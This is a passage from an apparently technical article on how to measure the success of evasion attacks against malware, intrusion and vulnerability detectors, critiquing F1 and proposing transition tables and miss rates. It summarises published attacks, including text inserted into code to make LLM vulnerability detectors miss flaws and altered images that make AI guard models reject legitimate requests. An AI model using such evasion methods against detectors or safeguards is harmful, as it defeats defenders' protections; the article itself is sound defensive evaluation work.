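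Opitz also reviewed the reasons that papers give for choosing a metric and found few convincing ones. A typical paper mentions that the classes are imbalanced and then picks a macro score without explaining how the score handles the imbalance. Weighted F1 does worst in his analysis, partly because it isn't monotonic, meaning that adding a correct prediction can lower the score. In an evasion test, for example, a detector that catches all 100 malicious inputs and raises 900 false alarms on 9,900 benign ones has a weighted F1 of 0.945. If the evaluator adds attacked copies of the 100 malicious inputs and the detector catches every one, weighted F1 falls to 0.940 even though the attack failed completely, because the malicious class, which has the lower F1, now carries more weight.

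Scores averaged over classes make more sense for image classifiers, which have no malicious class. Zarras and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the limits*, ran evasion attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects, and compared them by accuracy, F1 and misclassification rate. A malware detector has one class that the attacker is trying to escape, and averaging can hide a drop in that class's score.

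### Attacked copies added to the clean test set

An evaluator can also unintentionally hide an attack's effect by leaving the original malicious inputs in the test set alongside their attacked versions. The detector still catches most of the originals, which keeps the F1-score higher than it would be without them. The running example shows how much the score depends on the composition of the test set.

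| Attacked test set | TP | FN | FP | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked versions replace the originals | 600 | 400 | 90 | 0.870 | 0.60 | 0.710 |
| All attacked versions join the originals | 1,500 | 500 | 90 | 0.943 | 0.75 | 0.836 |
| Only the 300 successful evasions join the originals | 900 | 400 | 90 | 0.909 | 0.69 | 0.786 |

The attack and the detector are the same in every row. Adding all the attacked versions to the originals lowers F1 only from 0.905 to 0.836, although recall on the attacked inputs is 0.60. Precision rises above its clean value of 0.909, because the set now has twice as many malicious inputs but the same number of benign ones. The originals also keep F1 on this mixed set from falling below 0.602, the score it would have if every attacked version evaded the detector.

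*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) uses a set of this kind. Its "adversarial test set" is the clean test set extended with altered versions of its malicious files. The attack, MAB-malware, learns by trial and error which changes to a Windows program get it past a detector, such as adding harmless sections or renaming existing ones. The researchers ran it against a standard detector, the same detector after one round of retraining on attacked files, and a detector retrained repeatedly as the attacker adapted. The paper reports accuracy, precision and recall on the adversarial test set but not F1, which can be calculated from the precision and recall.

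| Malware family and detector | Evasion rate | Precision | Recall | F1 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes, standard | 95.83% | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| DCRat, standard | 96.00% | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| DCRat, retrained once | 90.00% | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Strab, standard | 77.36% | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Strab, retrained once | 45.28% | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The detector with a recall of 0.51 stopped only about one in 24 attacks, according to the evasion rate in the same row, although its recall suggests that it stopped half. The F1-scores also rank the attacks in the wrong order. The standard Strab detector has the lowest F1 in the table, although the attack succeeded on it far less often than on the standard Mokes and DCRat detectors. This is partly because the Strab detector made more mistakes on the clean files, which are still in the set.

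The set's contents seem to differ from the stated definition. If it contained every altered file, the standard Strab detector, with a clean recall of 0.89 and an evasion rate of 77.36%, would have a recall of about 0.56. If the only altered files in it were those that evaded detection, recall would be 0.89 / 1.7736, or 0.50, which matches the published value. After one round of retraining, the two assumptions give 0.72 and 0.61, and the published value is 0.61. The other rows also fit the second assumption, so the researchers probably added only the successful evasions. Recall on such a set is the clean recall divided by one plus the evasion rate. It can never drop below half its clean value, so a recall of about 0.5 is close to the worst possible result.

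The paper reports the evasion rate beside the recall and describes the standard detectors as nearly defenceless, so it doesn't mislead on this point. A later comparison could mislead readers if it copied the recall, or an F1 calculated from it, without the evasion rate.

### Which criticisms of the F-measure matter here

Statisticians and computer scientists have criticised the F-measure for years, mostly with ordinary classification in mind. Not all of their objections apply to evasion attacks.

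The best-known complaint about F1, that it ignores true negatives, matters much less in a before-and-after comparison. Both runs use the same number of benign inputs, so the number of false alarms determines the number of true negatives. Powers considers this defence in general terms and answers that it fails when there are no true positives. In an evasion test, this happens when every malicious input evades the detector, and F1 is then zero whether the detector raises 90 false alarms or 9,000. The complaint matters more when the F1-scores being compared come from test sets with different numbers of benign inputs, because F1 also depends on the base rate.

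Powers also objects that 1 − F1 isn't a proper distance. It violates the triangle inequality, so going from one set of items to another through a third can be shorter than going directly. This has no bearing on whether a piece of malware got past a detector, but it matters to people who group items by similarity. Powers grants that it may seem academic to others.

A more relevant objection concerns the weights hidden inside the score. Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, studied programs that decide whether two database records describe the same person. They show that F1, besides being a harmonic mean, is also an ordinary weighted average,

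$$F_1 = pR + (1 - p)P, \qquad p = \frac{TP + FN}{2TP + FP + FN},$$

where P is precision. The weight p on recall depends on the results of the classifier under test. Hand and Christen think this is a basic flaw, because the relative importance of recall and precision ought to come from the problem and the user. Christen and colleagues compare it to measuring with an elastic ruler.

An attack changes the weights that the F1-score gives to precision and recall. In the running example, the weight on recall rises from 0.50 to 0.59 when the attack lowers the score to 0.710. If 545 extra false alarms lower the score to 0.710 instead, the weight on recall is 0.39, so two equal F1-scores can weight recall quite differently.

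How much the shifting weights matter depends on whether one reads F1 as a weighted average, and the harmonic mean is a consistent formula without that reading. When the benign results are fixed, the weights can't change how F1 ranks attacks. But they make the size of a drop in F1 hard to interpret, because the scores before and after an attack are averages with different weights.

Hand and Christen's remedy doesn't suit an evasion test. They recommend setting each method's threshold so that all methods flag the same number of items, which makes the weights equal. In the running example, the attack reduces alarms from 990 to 690, so an evaluator following this advice would lower the threshold until the detector flagged 990 inputs again. The lower threshold would catch some of the missed malware and add false alarms, and the resulting score would describe a detector that wasn't running during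 the attack. An evaluator who wants to know what got past the deployed detector can more simply report recall alone.

Evaluators often run an attack on several malware families and report the mean F1. Powers argues that F1-scores don't average meaningfully over classes, runs or datasets, because each score is relative to its own mixture of true and predicted positives. For example, suppose a detector has no false alarms and is tested on two families of equal size. If the attack gets half of each family through, both F1-scores are 0.667, and so is their mean. If it gets all of one family through and none of the other, the scores are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. The same number of malicious files evade detection in both cases, and mean recall is 0.5 in both, because recall is the proportion of malicious files detected and the families are equally large.

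The critics draw different conclusions from these traits. Powers says the F-measure is never the best choice, though he concedes that it is "not unreasonable" when only one class is of interest, the same condition that Christen and colleagues set. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) is more tolerant, treating such traits as properties that may or may not suit a particular question rather than as shortcomings.

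For evasion attacks, the tolerant principle leads to much the same conclusion as Powers's verdict. An evaluator who wants to know how useful a detector remains to its operators during an attack may well want a score that responds to false alarms. But the success of an evasion attack depends only on how many detected malicious inputs it turned into misses. When the benign results are fixed, recall ranks attacks in the same order as F1 and measures their size without distortion. If the benign results change, F1 can move in the wrong direction, while recall still reflects the misses.

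## Counting the malicious inputs that get through

Recall shows how many malicious inputs a detector misses after an attack, but not whether it missed the same ones before. In the running example, the misses rise from 100 to 400. This could mean either that 300 detected inputs became misses and nothing else changed, or that 400 detected inputs became misses while the detector caught all 100 it had missed before. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by recording the detector's label for every input before and after the attack.

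### The transition table

A transition table sets each malicious input's label before the attack against its label after it. Suppose the records for the running example give these counts:

| | Detected after | Missed after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detected before** | 590 | 310 | 900 |
| **Missed before** | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The two confusion matrices already gave the row and column totals, so only the four inner cells are new. The attack made the detector miss 310 inputs it had previously caught and catch 10 it had previously missed, for the net change of 300 used so far. Under this example's success criterion, the evaluator starts with 310 candidate successes and removes any files that no longer work.

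The 10 newly caught inputs are a loss for the attacker. Altering a file can add suspicious features as well as remove them, especially if the attacker designed the changes for a different detector.

Evaluators can calculate three measures of evasion from this table:

- **The conditional evasion rate** is 310 / 900, or 34.4%. It estimates how likely the attack is to hide an input that the detector would otherwise have caught.
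- **The attacked miss rate** is 400 / 1,000, or 40%. It is the share of malicious inputs that get through if the attacker alters all of them.
- **The rise in the miss rate** is 40% − 10%, or 30 percentage points. It is the additional share of malicious inputs that get through because of the attack.

A short formula connects them. Let m be the miss rate before the attack, e the conditional evasion rate, and c the share of previously missed inputs that the detector now catches. Then

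$$\text{attacked miss rate} = (1-m)\,e + m\,(1-c),$$

$$\text{rise in the miss rate} = (1-m)\,e - m\,c.$$

For the running example, the first line gives 0.9 × 0.344 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.40. If the detector misses no malicious inputs on clean data, m is zero and all three measures equal e. They can differ widely if the detector already misses many.

If a paper reports only recall before and after an attack, readers can't determine e exactly. In the running example, a net change of 300 could mean anywhere from 300 to 400 hidden inputs, which gives a conditional evasion rate between 33.3% and 44.4%.

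### Two malware collections in opposite order

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, published enough counts to fill in two large transition tables. They ran five programs that automatically alter Windows malware, one of them in two configurations, and tested the output against EMBER, a public malware detector that scores features of a file such as its imported functions, sections and text. They used two malware collections, one labelled by family and the other by type, such as trojan or spyware.

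The last row of counts and the rises in the table below follow from the published figures by subtraction.

| | Family-labelled | Type-labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before, missed after | 18,441 | 23,239 |
| Detected before and after | 309 | 1,965 |
| Missed before, detected after | 3,001 | 218 |
| Missed before and after | 22,596 | 8,174 |
| **Conditional evasion rate** | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| **Attacked miss rate** | 92.5% | 93.5% |
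| **Rise in the miss rate** | 34.8 points | 68.5 points |

The attack worked better on the family-labelled files when measured by the conditional evasion rate. It worked slightly better on the type-labelled files when measured by the miss rate under attack, and much better on them when measured by the rise in the miss rate.

The rises differ so much because EMBER detected only 42% of the family-labelled files to begin with. Its miss rate on that collection went from 57.9% to 92.5%, so even a perfect attack could have added only about 42 points. On the type-labelled files the miss rate started at 26.2% and reached 93.5%. (The two starting rates describe the original collections. The programs produced no usable version of some files, and without those files the starting rates are 57.7% and 25.0%, which the table uses.)

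Which collection has the higher miss rate after the attack depends on 3,001 family-labelled files that EMBER missed before alteration but detected afterwards. Such files make up nearly 12% of the previously missed files in the family-labelled collection and under 3% in the other. All but one of the 3,001 were altered by Pesidious, a program designed to evade a different detector. That detector flagged many files that EMBER classified as benign, so Pesidious altered files that EMBER already missed.

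An attacker who could check files against EMBER would send those 3,001 files in their original form. If a file counted as a miss when either its original or its altered version got through, the miss rates would be 99.3% for the family-labelled files and 94.2% for the type-labelled ones, the same order as the conditional evasion rates. The published attacked miss rates therefore describe an attacker who alters every file without checking whether it helps.

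All of these figures also apply to an attacker with several tools. For each file, Košťál and Jureček compared the versions from all the programs and generally kept the one with the lowest EMBER score, preferring versions no more than 1.5 times the original size. A single program would probably do worse. They cite published evasion rates of 54% to 99% against EMBER for four of the programs used alone, although on different test files. They did not check whether the altered files still worked, so the share of usable evasions could be lower.

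The figures also do not apply to other detectors. EMBER dates from 2018, and its 2024 successor detected 97.6% of the original family-labelled files. Most of the ten leading antivirus products in the study resisted the altered files fairly well.

Faulty outputs can also corrupt a transition table. Pesidious sometimes returned the same altered file for several different inputs, and sometimes returned the input unchanged. The first fault occurred 2,143 times in the type-labelled collection. Košťál and Jureček rejected both kinds of output. If they had kept the unchanged files, those that EMBER already missed would have counted towards the miss rate after the attack, even though the attack had not changed them. Comparing the cryptographic hashes of the files before and after an attack finds both faults.

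### A high F1-score on clean files

Košťál and Jureček also trained new detectors on data from the two collections, using EMBER's features and the same type of model. The detector trained on family-labelled data had an F1 of 0.9960 and a recall of 0.9922 on clean test files, but missed 26.13% of the altered malware set aside for testing. The detector trained on type-labelled data had an F1 of 0.9871 and missed 72.9%.

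The paper calls these last figures "evasion rates", as it does the 98.4% and 92.2% against EMBER. But the new figures are attacked miss rates, because they are shares of all the altered files, including any whose originals the new detector would have missed anyway. The difference between the two measures is probably under one percentage point for a detector that misses fewer than 1% of unaltered malicious files. It was about six points for EMBER on the family-labelled collection.

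The next experiment added altered malware to the training data. Some or all of it was wrongly labelled "benign", as might happen if the labels came from another detector that the malware had fooled. This is a poisoning attack, but its effect is later evasion. When mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the family-labelled training data, the retrained detector missed 92.8% of the altered malware in the test, up from 26.1%. Its F1 in the paper's heatmap is 0.9960, the same as the original detector's to four decimal places.

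The heatmap covers 99 retrained detectors, with different amounts of added malware and different shares of wrong labels. Their F1-scores all lie between 0.9890 and 0.9966. With the same 0.5% of added malware but correct labels, F1 was 0.9965. Correct labels generally made the detectors better at catching altered malware, so a detector that became more robust and one that became almost useless against this attack have nearly identical F1-scores.

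This failure comes from the choice of test files rather than the formula for F1. Košťál and Jureček calculated F1 on clean files only, so no attacked input could affect it. Recall on those files would have been just as uninformative, since a detector with an F1 of 0.9960 must have a recall of at least 0.992. Replacing F1 with recall helps only if the evaluator measures recall on attacked inputs.

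The clean scores also overstate how well the detector works. The family-labelled collection contains many similar files, and Košťál and Jureček think the detector overfitted to them. On clean files from the type-labelled collection, its recall was only 0.2753.

### Detectors that catch different inputs

The conditional evasion rate can mislead when used to compare detectors, because its denominator is the number of malicious inputs that each detector caught before the attack. A detector that catches only the most obvious malware has a small denominator, and those inputs may be hard to disguise, so its evasion rate may be low even though it detects little malware.

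Suppose we compare the detector in the running example with a second one that catches 500 of the 1,000 malicious inputs before the attack. The first detector also catches all 500.

| | Running example | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before the attack | 900 | 500 |
| Of these, missed after it | 310 | 50 |
| Conditional evasion rate | 34.4% | 10% |
| Missed after it, among the shared 500 | 60 | 50 |
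| Evasion rate on the shared 500 | 12% | 10% |
| All misses after the attack | 400 | 550 |

The conditional evasion rates suggest that the second detector is more than three times as robust. On the 500 inputs that both detectors catch, however, they perform almost equally. The first detector's other 250 losses are all inputs that the second never caught in the first place. (The total of 550 assumes that the second detector catches none of its earlier misses after the attack.)

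Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, propose comparing detectors only on shared inputs of this kind. They studied AdvDA, a detector whose operators retrain it each month with a few hundred newly labelled files to keep up with changes in malware. They compared the ordinary version with eight versions trained to resist attacks. For each month and each allowed false-alarm rate, they attacked only the malware that all nine versions had detected before any attack, which they call the common malware set.

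One of the attacks, MalGuise, rewrites a program's internal function calls without changing what the program is meant to do. Two of the defences were trained on malware altered by MalGuise. The table gives their results, averaged over five months and three false-alarm rates. The last column roughly estimates the miss rate under attack for all malware. This estimate assumes that the success rate on the common set applies to everything the detector catches, and that none of the detector's earlier misses become detections.

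| Version of AdvDA | MalGuise success on common set | Unaltered malware detected | Estimated attacked miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.9% | 70.3% | 39% |
| Trained on altered recent malware | 5.1% | 70.0% | 34% |
| Trained on altered recent and older malware | 3.2% | 31.3% | 70% |

The version with the lowest attack success rate detects less than a third of unaltered malware, so an attacker could get most malware past it without using MalGuise. The common set does not show this because it excludes every file that any of the nine versions misses.

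The calculation in the last column probably overstates how well the first two versions perform, because many of the files they detect lie outside the common set and may be easier to hide than those inside it. But MalGuise would have to succeed on about 57% of all the files the ordinary version detects for that version to miss as much malware as the last one. Li and colleagues report the detection rates on unaltered malware next to the attack success rates, and recommend the defence in the middle row.

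Another drawback is that the weakest detector largely determines the common set. For September 2024, at the lowest false-alarm rate, the set contained only 54 of the dataset's 1,337 malware samples from that month, so a single file changes the success rate by almost two percentage points. The largest common set had 541 files. If an evaluator added a tenth, even weaker detector, the set would shrink again and the success rates of the other nine could change, even though those detectors had not changed. Success rates on a common set are therefore comparable within a study but not between studies.

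Li and colleagues checked how hard their common set was to attack. MalGuise succeeded on over 90% of it against MalConv, the detector that reads a file's raw bytes. The 12.9% against ordinary AdvDA is therefore not simply the result of selecting files that MalGuise cannot hide from any detector.

The attacked miss rate avoids the problem of unequal denominators because every detector faces the same 1,000 inputs. It measures resistance to the attack and ordinary detection ability together, and a buyer choosing between two detectors needs that combined measure. A researcher testing whether a defence itself makes malware harder to hide will learn more from the common set, provided the detection rates on unaltered malware appear next to the results.

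### When recall rises under attack

*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* tests six detectors of malicious messages inside a car and mainly reports recall. When the attacker knew the detector completely, the largest drop in recall on the harder of two datasets was from 0.84 to 0.24. This happened to one detector when the malicious messages contained random values.

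On the easier dataset, all six detectors caught every malicious message before the attack, and the largest fall in recall was 85 points. Since that detector had no earlier misses, its conditional evasion rate and its miss rate under attack are both 85%, and its miss rate rose by 85 points. For the 60-point fall on the harder dataset, the three figures are not all equal, because the detector already missed 16% of the malicious messages before the attack.

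Attackers who don't know the detector can prepare their changes on a substitute model and hope they also work on the real target. These transferred attacks were weaker on average, and some increased recall by up to 16.8 points. The researchers suggest that an attacker with limited knowledge may make the malicious messages more conspicuous. This is plausible, and Pesidious had a similar effect on the 3,001 files that EMBER began to detect.

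However, the largest rise is odd because the average size of the changes in that test is given as 0.0. This average takes the largest change to any field in each message, on a scale from 0 to 1. The messages in the test gradually force one of the car's signals down to zero, and the attacker prepared the changes on a model called CANdito. CANdito's own recall stayed the same, but the recall of four other detectors rose by 12 to 17 points.

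If the attack changed nothing, each detector should have given every message the same label as before. Rounding may explain why the results differ. The paper gives these averages to two decimal places, so 0.0 could stand for anything below 0.005. On the easier dataset, recall fell by 85 points in tests that also have an average change of 0.0, so small changes, or large changes to very few messages, might greatly affect recall. It is also possible that the baseline and attacked tests did not use exactly the same messages. The reported averages are consistent with both explanations.

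An evaluator can test for such a mismatch by running the whole procedure with an attack that changes nothing. If the detector is deterministic, the two cells of the transition table where the label changes should then be empty, and the row totals should match the baseline. Any other result points to a difference in the test set, the preprocessing or the threshold.

Even if the sets match, an attack that raises recall may still have hidden some messages. The detector with the 16.8-point rise caught 51% of the messages before the attack and 68% after it. It could have lost anywhere from none to 63% of its earlier detections, with the highest loss occurring if it newly caught every message it had missed before. Such a high loss is unlikely, but an attacker able to test messages beforehand would care about every one that newly escaped detection, and only a transition table would show how many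 did.

### How much the attacker may change

An attack that fails when it can change only five bytes of a file may succeed when it can change fifty. Each of the three measures therefore applies to one limit on the attacker's changes, and an evaluator can learn more by plotting the measure against a range of limits.

*Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (Huang, Verma and colleagues, 2019) plots such curves for a detector that examines how often a program calls each of 491 Windows functions. The attacker could only add calls. With changes to 12 of the 491 counts, the detection rate on 28,874 malware samples fell to 9.9%. The paper reports this as 26,015 evasions, but that number is 90.1% of all the samples, so it includes any that the detector missed before the attack. In another test, on a smaller set, the detection rate for unaltered malware was 88.3%. If the same rate applied to the 28,874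 samples, about 3,400 of the 26,015 would have got through without any changes.

If a strength curve begins at zero changes, its first point is the ordinary miss rate. Huang and colleagues also drew a curve for random additions, which did not lower the detection rate. Without such a control, an evaluator couldn't tell whether the attack had found a specific weakness or the detector just handled unfamiliar files badly.

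Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, show how little a success rate means without a limit. They attacked Magika, a model that Gmail used to identify the type of an attached file and send it to a suitable malware scanner. Against the undefended model, their attack eventually succeeded on every file. The useful comparison is how many bytes it had to change:

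| Test | Bytes changed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows the model and may change any byte | 5 | 90% |
| Attacker knows the model and must keep the file format valid | 13 | 90% |
| Attacker prepares the changes on one substitute model | 10 | 35% |
| Well-resourced attacker against the defended model | 50 | 20% |

Magika identifies file types rather than detecting malware, so an attack on it succeeds when it mistakes one type of file for another. The malware gets through only if the scanner that receives it by mistake also misses it. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated this with one malicious PDF, which they sent through Gmail to one of their own accounts after removing its file extension.

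They also doubt that the number of changed bytes is the right measure of an attack's strength. People can see a large change to an image, but nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious file, so altering a hundred bytes in a hidden comment is no more noticeable than altering ten. They still find the count useful for comparing defences and for showing how fragile a model is. For other attacks, the horizontal axis might better show the number of queries, the computing time or the growth in file size, whichever would limit the attacker first.

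A single point on the curve can make a defence look much better than it is. In a laboratory attack on AdvDA, Li and colleagues also directly changed the images it makes from files, though the changed images may not correspond to working programs. One defence, trained on small changes to the pixel values, held the attack's success rate to 3.2% when the attacker was limited to changes of the same size. When the attacker could change each pixel by four times as much, the success rate was 75.9%.

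The shape of the curve can also reveal a weak attack. An attacker who may change up to 50 bytes can still change only 10, so the best possible success rate cannot fall as the limit rises. If a measured curve falls, the search has failed to find changes that were available, and the detector may be less robust than the curve suggests. Success rates against CADE, the drift detector described earlier, fall in this way.

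### How often the attacker may try

The earlier calculation for repeated tries has a general form. If k independent tries each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

An attacker with a 2% chance of success per try has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. That chance passes 50% at 35 tries and reaches 95% at 149.

The formula usually overstates the result when 2% is an average over many files. Suppose that a tenth of the files have a 20% chance of evading the detector at each try and the rest have none. The average is still 2% per try, but after 50 tries nearly all the files in the first group will have got through and none of the others, which is about 10% of the total instead of 64%. A low success rate per try could therefore come from an attack that nearly always works given enough tries, or from one that works only on a small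 minority of files.

An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula. MalGuise, for example, uses the detector's score for each version of a file to decide what to change next. Li and colleagues gave it six rounds of 40 search steps per file. A "success" in their results therefore means that at least one version in that search got through, so the 12.9% against ordinary AdvDA is not the chance that a single altered file would evade detection.

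An evaluator can avoid relying on the formula by recording how many tries each file needed and reporting the share of files that got through within 1, 10 and 50 tries. The count should include queries to the target detector during the search, because a real detector's operator might notice them. Queries to a substitute model belong in a separate count, because the defender cannot see them.

Each failed try may also raise an alarm, and a mail service might block a sender after ten failures. If each try independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is only 18%. Blocking the sender gives little protection if the attacker can change accounts freely or test the files on a private copy of the detector.

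In the running example, the detector still catches 590 of the 900 malicious inputs it caught before, and another 10 that it had missed. So far the attacker has sent one altered version of each malicious input. Suppose the attacker sends 50 more versions of each of the 600 caught inputs, and each version has an independent 2% chance of getting through. About 382 more inputs would then get through at least once, raising the share of malicious inputs that got through from 40% to about 78%.

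## Counting false alarms and setting the threshold

The detector in the running example raised 90 false alarms both before and after the attack, because the attacker altered only malicious inputs and the threshold stayed the same. A paper that describes such an attack but reports a different number of false alarms afterwards needs to explain the difference.

Some explanations are mundane. The evaluator may have drawn a new sample of benign inputs, or the detector may be a language model that doesn't always give the same answer. The detector may also adapt to recent traffic. CASCADE, the layered defence described earlier, could label the same text differently depending on its position in the test set. Otherwise, there are three likely causes:

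- An attacker altered benign inputs to provoke alarms.
- A perturbation or cleaning step changed every input, benign and malicious.
- The defender changed the detector, for example by lowering its threshold or retraining it.

False alarms count as a success for an attacker who meant to provoke them. If the evaluator perturbs the whole test set, the resulting false alarms may be an artefact of the test, since few real attackers can edit everyone's mail. If a defender lowers the threshold, the extra false alarms are a drawback of that defence. An evaluator can separate these effects by changing one thing at a time. For example, *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026), a study of vehicle networks, perturbs benign and malicious traffic separately.

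Defenders also change detectors for reasons unrelated to any attack. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) measures how pruning, which removes connections from a neural network to make it smaller, affects a network intrusion detector. Pruning 80% of the connections in every layer raised the share of benign traffic flagged from 28.6% to 56.3%, averaged over five training runs. Some runs flagged more than four in five benign records, while others stayed near the original rate. An evaluator who attacked the pruned detector but took the false-alarm rate from the original would wrongly attribute the additional false alarms from pruning to the attack.

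### Following each benign input

The total number of false alarms can stay the same while different people suffer them. Suppose a mail service starts stripping the formatting from every message before the detector reads it, with these results for the 9,000 benign inputs:

| | Passed after | Flagged after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed before** | 8,850 | 60 | 8,910 |
| **Flagged before** | 60 | 30 | 90 |
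| **Total** | 8,910 | 90 | 9,000 |

The false-alarm rate is still 1%, but the detector now blocks 60 benign messages that it used to let through. These make up 0.67% of the 8,910 benign messages that passed before. The other 99.33% kept their benign label, a share called the benign-class invariance. Collateral damage is easiest to judge from both the newly flagged share and the net change in the false-alarm rate.

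It also helps to know what kind of benign input the detector flags. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) generates artificial activity logs that include legitimate work resembling an attack, such as nightly backups, emergency repairs and newly installed programs. Each look-alike has its own label, so an evaluator can trace a false alarm to its cause. Optional additions to the logs come from a separate random stream, so all the original events stay the same and the evaluator has the unchanged benign set needed for a before-and-after comparison.

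### False alarms on 500 harmless functions

*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* reports benign-class invariance for language models that search C and C++ code for security flaws. Here the positive class is "vulnerable", and a false alarm is a harmless function that the model calls vulnerable. The researchers tested 500 harmless functions in three ways:

- The clean false-alarm rate is the share of the unaltered functions that the model flags.
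- The sanitized false-alarm rate is the share it flags after a cleaning step, a possible defence, has removed comments and preprocessor directives (instructions to the compiler).
- Benign-class invariance is the share of functions labelled benign on clean input that keep this label under every attack. The attacks rename variables or insert text that never runs.

The recall column comes from a separate set of 5,000 vulnerable functions.

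| Model | Recall, clean | False alarms, clean | False alarms, sanitized | Benign-class invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 11.0% | 9.6% | 445 of 445 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 31.0% | 16.8% | 18.0% | 416 of 416 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 29.8% | 319 of 319 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 56.2% | 228 of 228 |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 70.0% | 63.4% | 150 of 150 |

Every model has an invariance of 100%, so the attacks created no new false alarms in this test. The researchers take this as a sign that the attacks cause targeted misses rather than corrupting labels indiscriminately. The measure can't fully support that conclusion, because an inserted string that made a model answer "benign" to any code would also produce an invariance of 100%.

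The harmless functions that each model flagged before the attack could settle the question, but invariance leaves them out. CodeAstra flagged 350 such functions. If the attacks also changed the model's answer to "benign" on most of these, they would be suppressing the answer "vulnerable" regardless of what the code contains. The false-alarm rate would then fall sharply under attack, and an evaluator who perturbed the whole test set could see little drop in precision even as the model missed many more vulnerable functions.

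The invariance also doesn't show whether a model was usable before the attack. CodeAstra flags 70.0% of harmless functions and 69.1% of vulnerable ones, so on these two sets its alarms carry almost no information about which functions are vulnerable. The attacks optimised against CodeAstra hid 99.88% of the vulnerabilities it had flagged, but a detector that flagged 70% of functions at random would have caught about as many. The researchers call CodeAstra and GPT-5-mini questionable as standalone checks, even without an attacker.

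The published false-alarm table omits StarCoder2-15B, the sixth model in the study. This model flagged 99.04% of the vulnerable functions, the highest recall of any model, but without its false-alarm rate a reader can't tell whether it recognises vulnerabilities or flags nearly every function.

A result of 100% on a small sample is also uncertain. If an event never occurs in n independent cases, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. With 150 functions for CodeAstra and 445 for Qwen, attacks of this kind could still turn up to about 2% and 0.7% of correctly passed functions, respectively, into false alarms.

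The sanitized column shows that a defence can raise or lower the number of false alarms. The cleaning step removed all the text that three of the five attacks relied on, so those attacks no longer worked. But it also changed the models' answers about ordinary code, because 57% of the functions contained comments. GPT-4o raised 32 fewer false alarms on cleaned code, while Llama3.1-8B raised six more. Llama also detected 133 more of the unattacked vulnerable functions, so cleaning seems to have made it slightly more likely to answer "vulnerable". These are net changes, so the number of newly flagged functions could be larger.

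### Alarms that an attacker provokes

The attacks on code were designed to hide vulnerabilities, so high invariance is little evidence of how a classifier would fare against an attacker who wants false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies such an attacker. The targets are four guard models, which check the images and text that people send to an AI service and block anything that violates its rules. The attacker publishes ordinary-looking photographs with subtle alterations. When other people download the photographs and use them in legitimate requests, the guard model rejects those requests.

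The researchers simulated ten realistic requests for each image, such as asking for an edit or a description. The guard models flagged at most 0.4% of these requests with the original images, and between 75.6% and 85.9%, depending on the model, with the altered images. Compressing or blurring the images before the check helped only a little. In one test, the best of three methods reduced the share of flagged requests from 78.4% to 61.4%.

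The rejected users may also be falsely accused. When the attack targeted a particular category, one guard model labelled about 80% of the requests as involving violent crime. A service that suspends accounts after repeated violations could therefore punish people who did nothing wrong.

The near-zero starting rate is partly a result of the design, because the researchers replaced any request that the guard model flagged when it was paired with the original image. Their success rate is therefore the counterpart, for benign requests, of the conditional evasion rate. It also assumes that the attacker has full access to the guard model. Images prepared for one model caused false alarms on only 0.7% to 3.7% of requests to the others, so a service with a private guard model would be much harder to disrupt. Shi and colleagues argue that repeated rejections would make users lose trust or switch off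 the safeguard, but they did not test this on people.

Similar attacks exist for text. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that false positives in language models' safeguards could block legitimate requests, and it called for evaluations of safeguards to include such cases. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) considers a service that has a classifier for hate speech or spam and a detector that warns moderators when someone seems to be attacking the classifier. The attacker triggers the detector while the classifier keeps giving correct answers. The paper argues that moderators would waste time on the warnings and might stop trusting them. The classifier's own confusion matrix would show no damage, so an evaluator has to count false alarms for every component that can raise one.

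### Setting the threshold on clean benign data

A defender usually has plenty of benign inputs before an attack but can't collect examples of attacks that nobody has yet devised. The false-alarm rate depends only on benign scores, so the defender can set it without knowing anything about the attacker. The defender chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate, scores a sample of benign inputs not used in training, and sets the threshold so that only that share of the scores exceeds it. For a 1% rate on 9,000 benign inputs, 90 scores lie above the threshold.

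The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on who has to deal with the alarms. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, tuned the same detector of malicious Python packages to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for PyPI, the main public repository, and to 10% for a company that checks only the packages its staff use. These settings produced about two false alarms a day at PyPI and about one at the company. PyPI had abandoned an earlier scanning trial because it produced too many false positives.

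A small benign sample makes the threshold imprecise. *Confidently Wrong* sets each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of 399 ordinary prompts, so only four prompts lie above it. On new prompts from the same source, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 2.5%. The paper reports a rate of 1.0% on the original 399 prompts, but that follows automatically from using them to set the threshold. A second benign sample would provide an independent check of the false-alarm rate.

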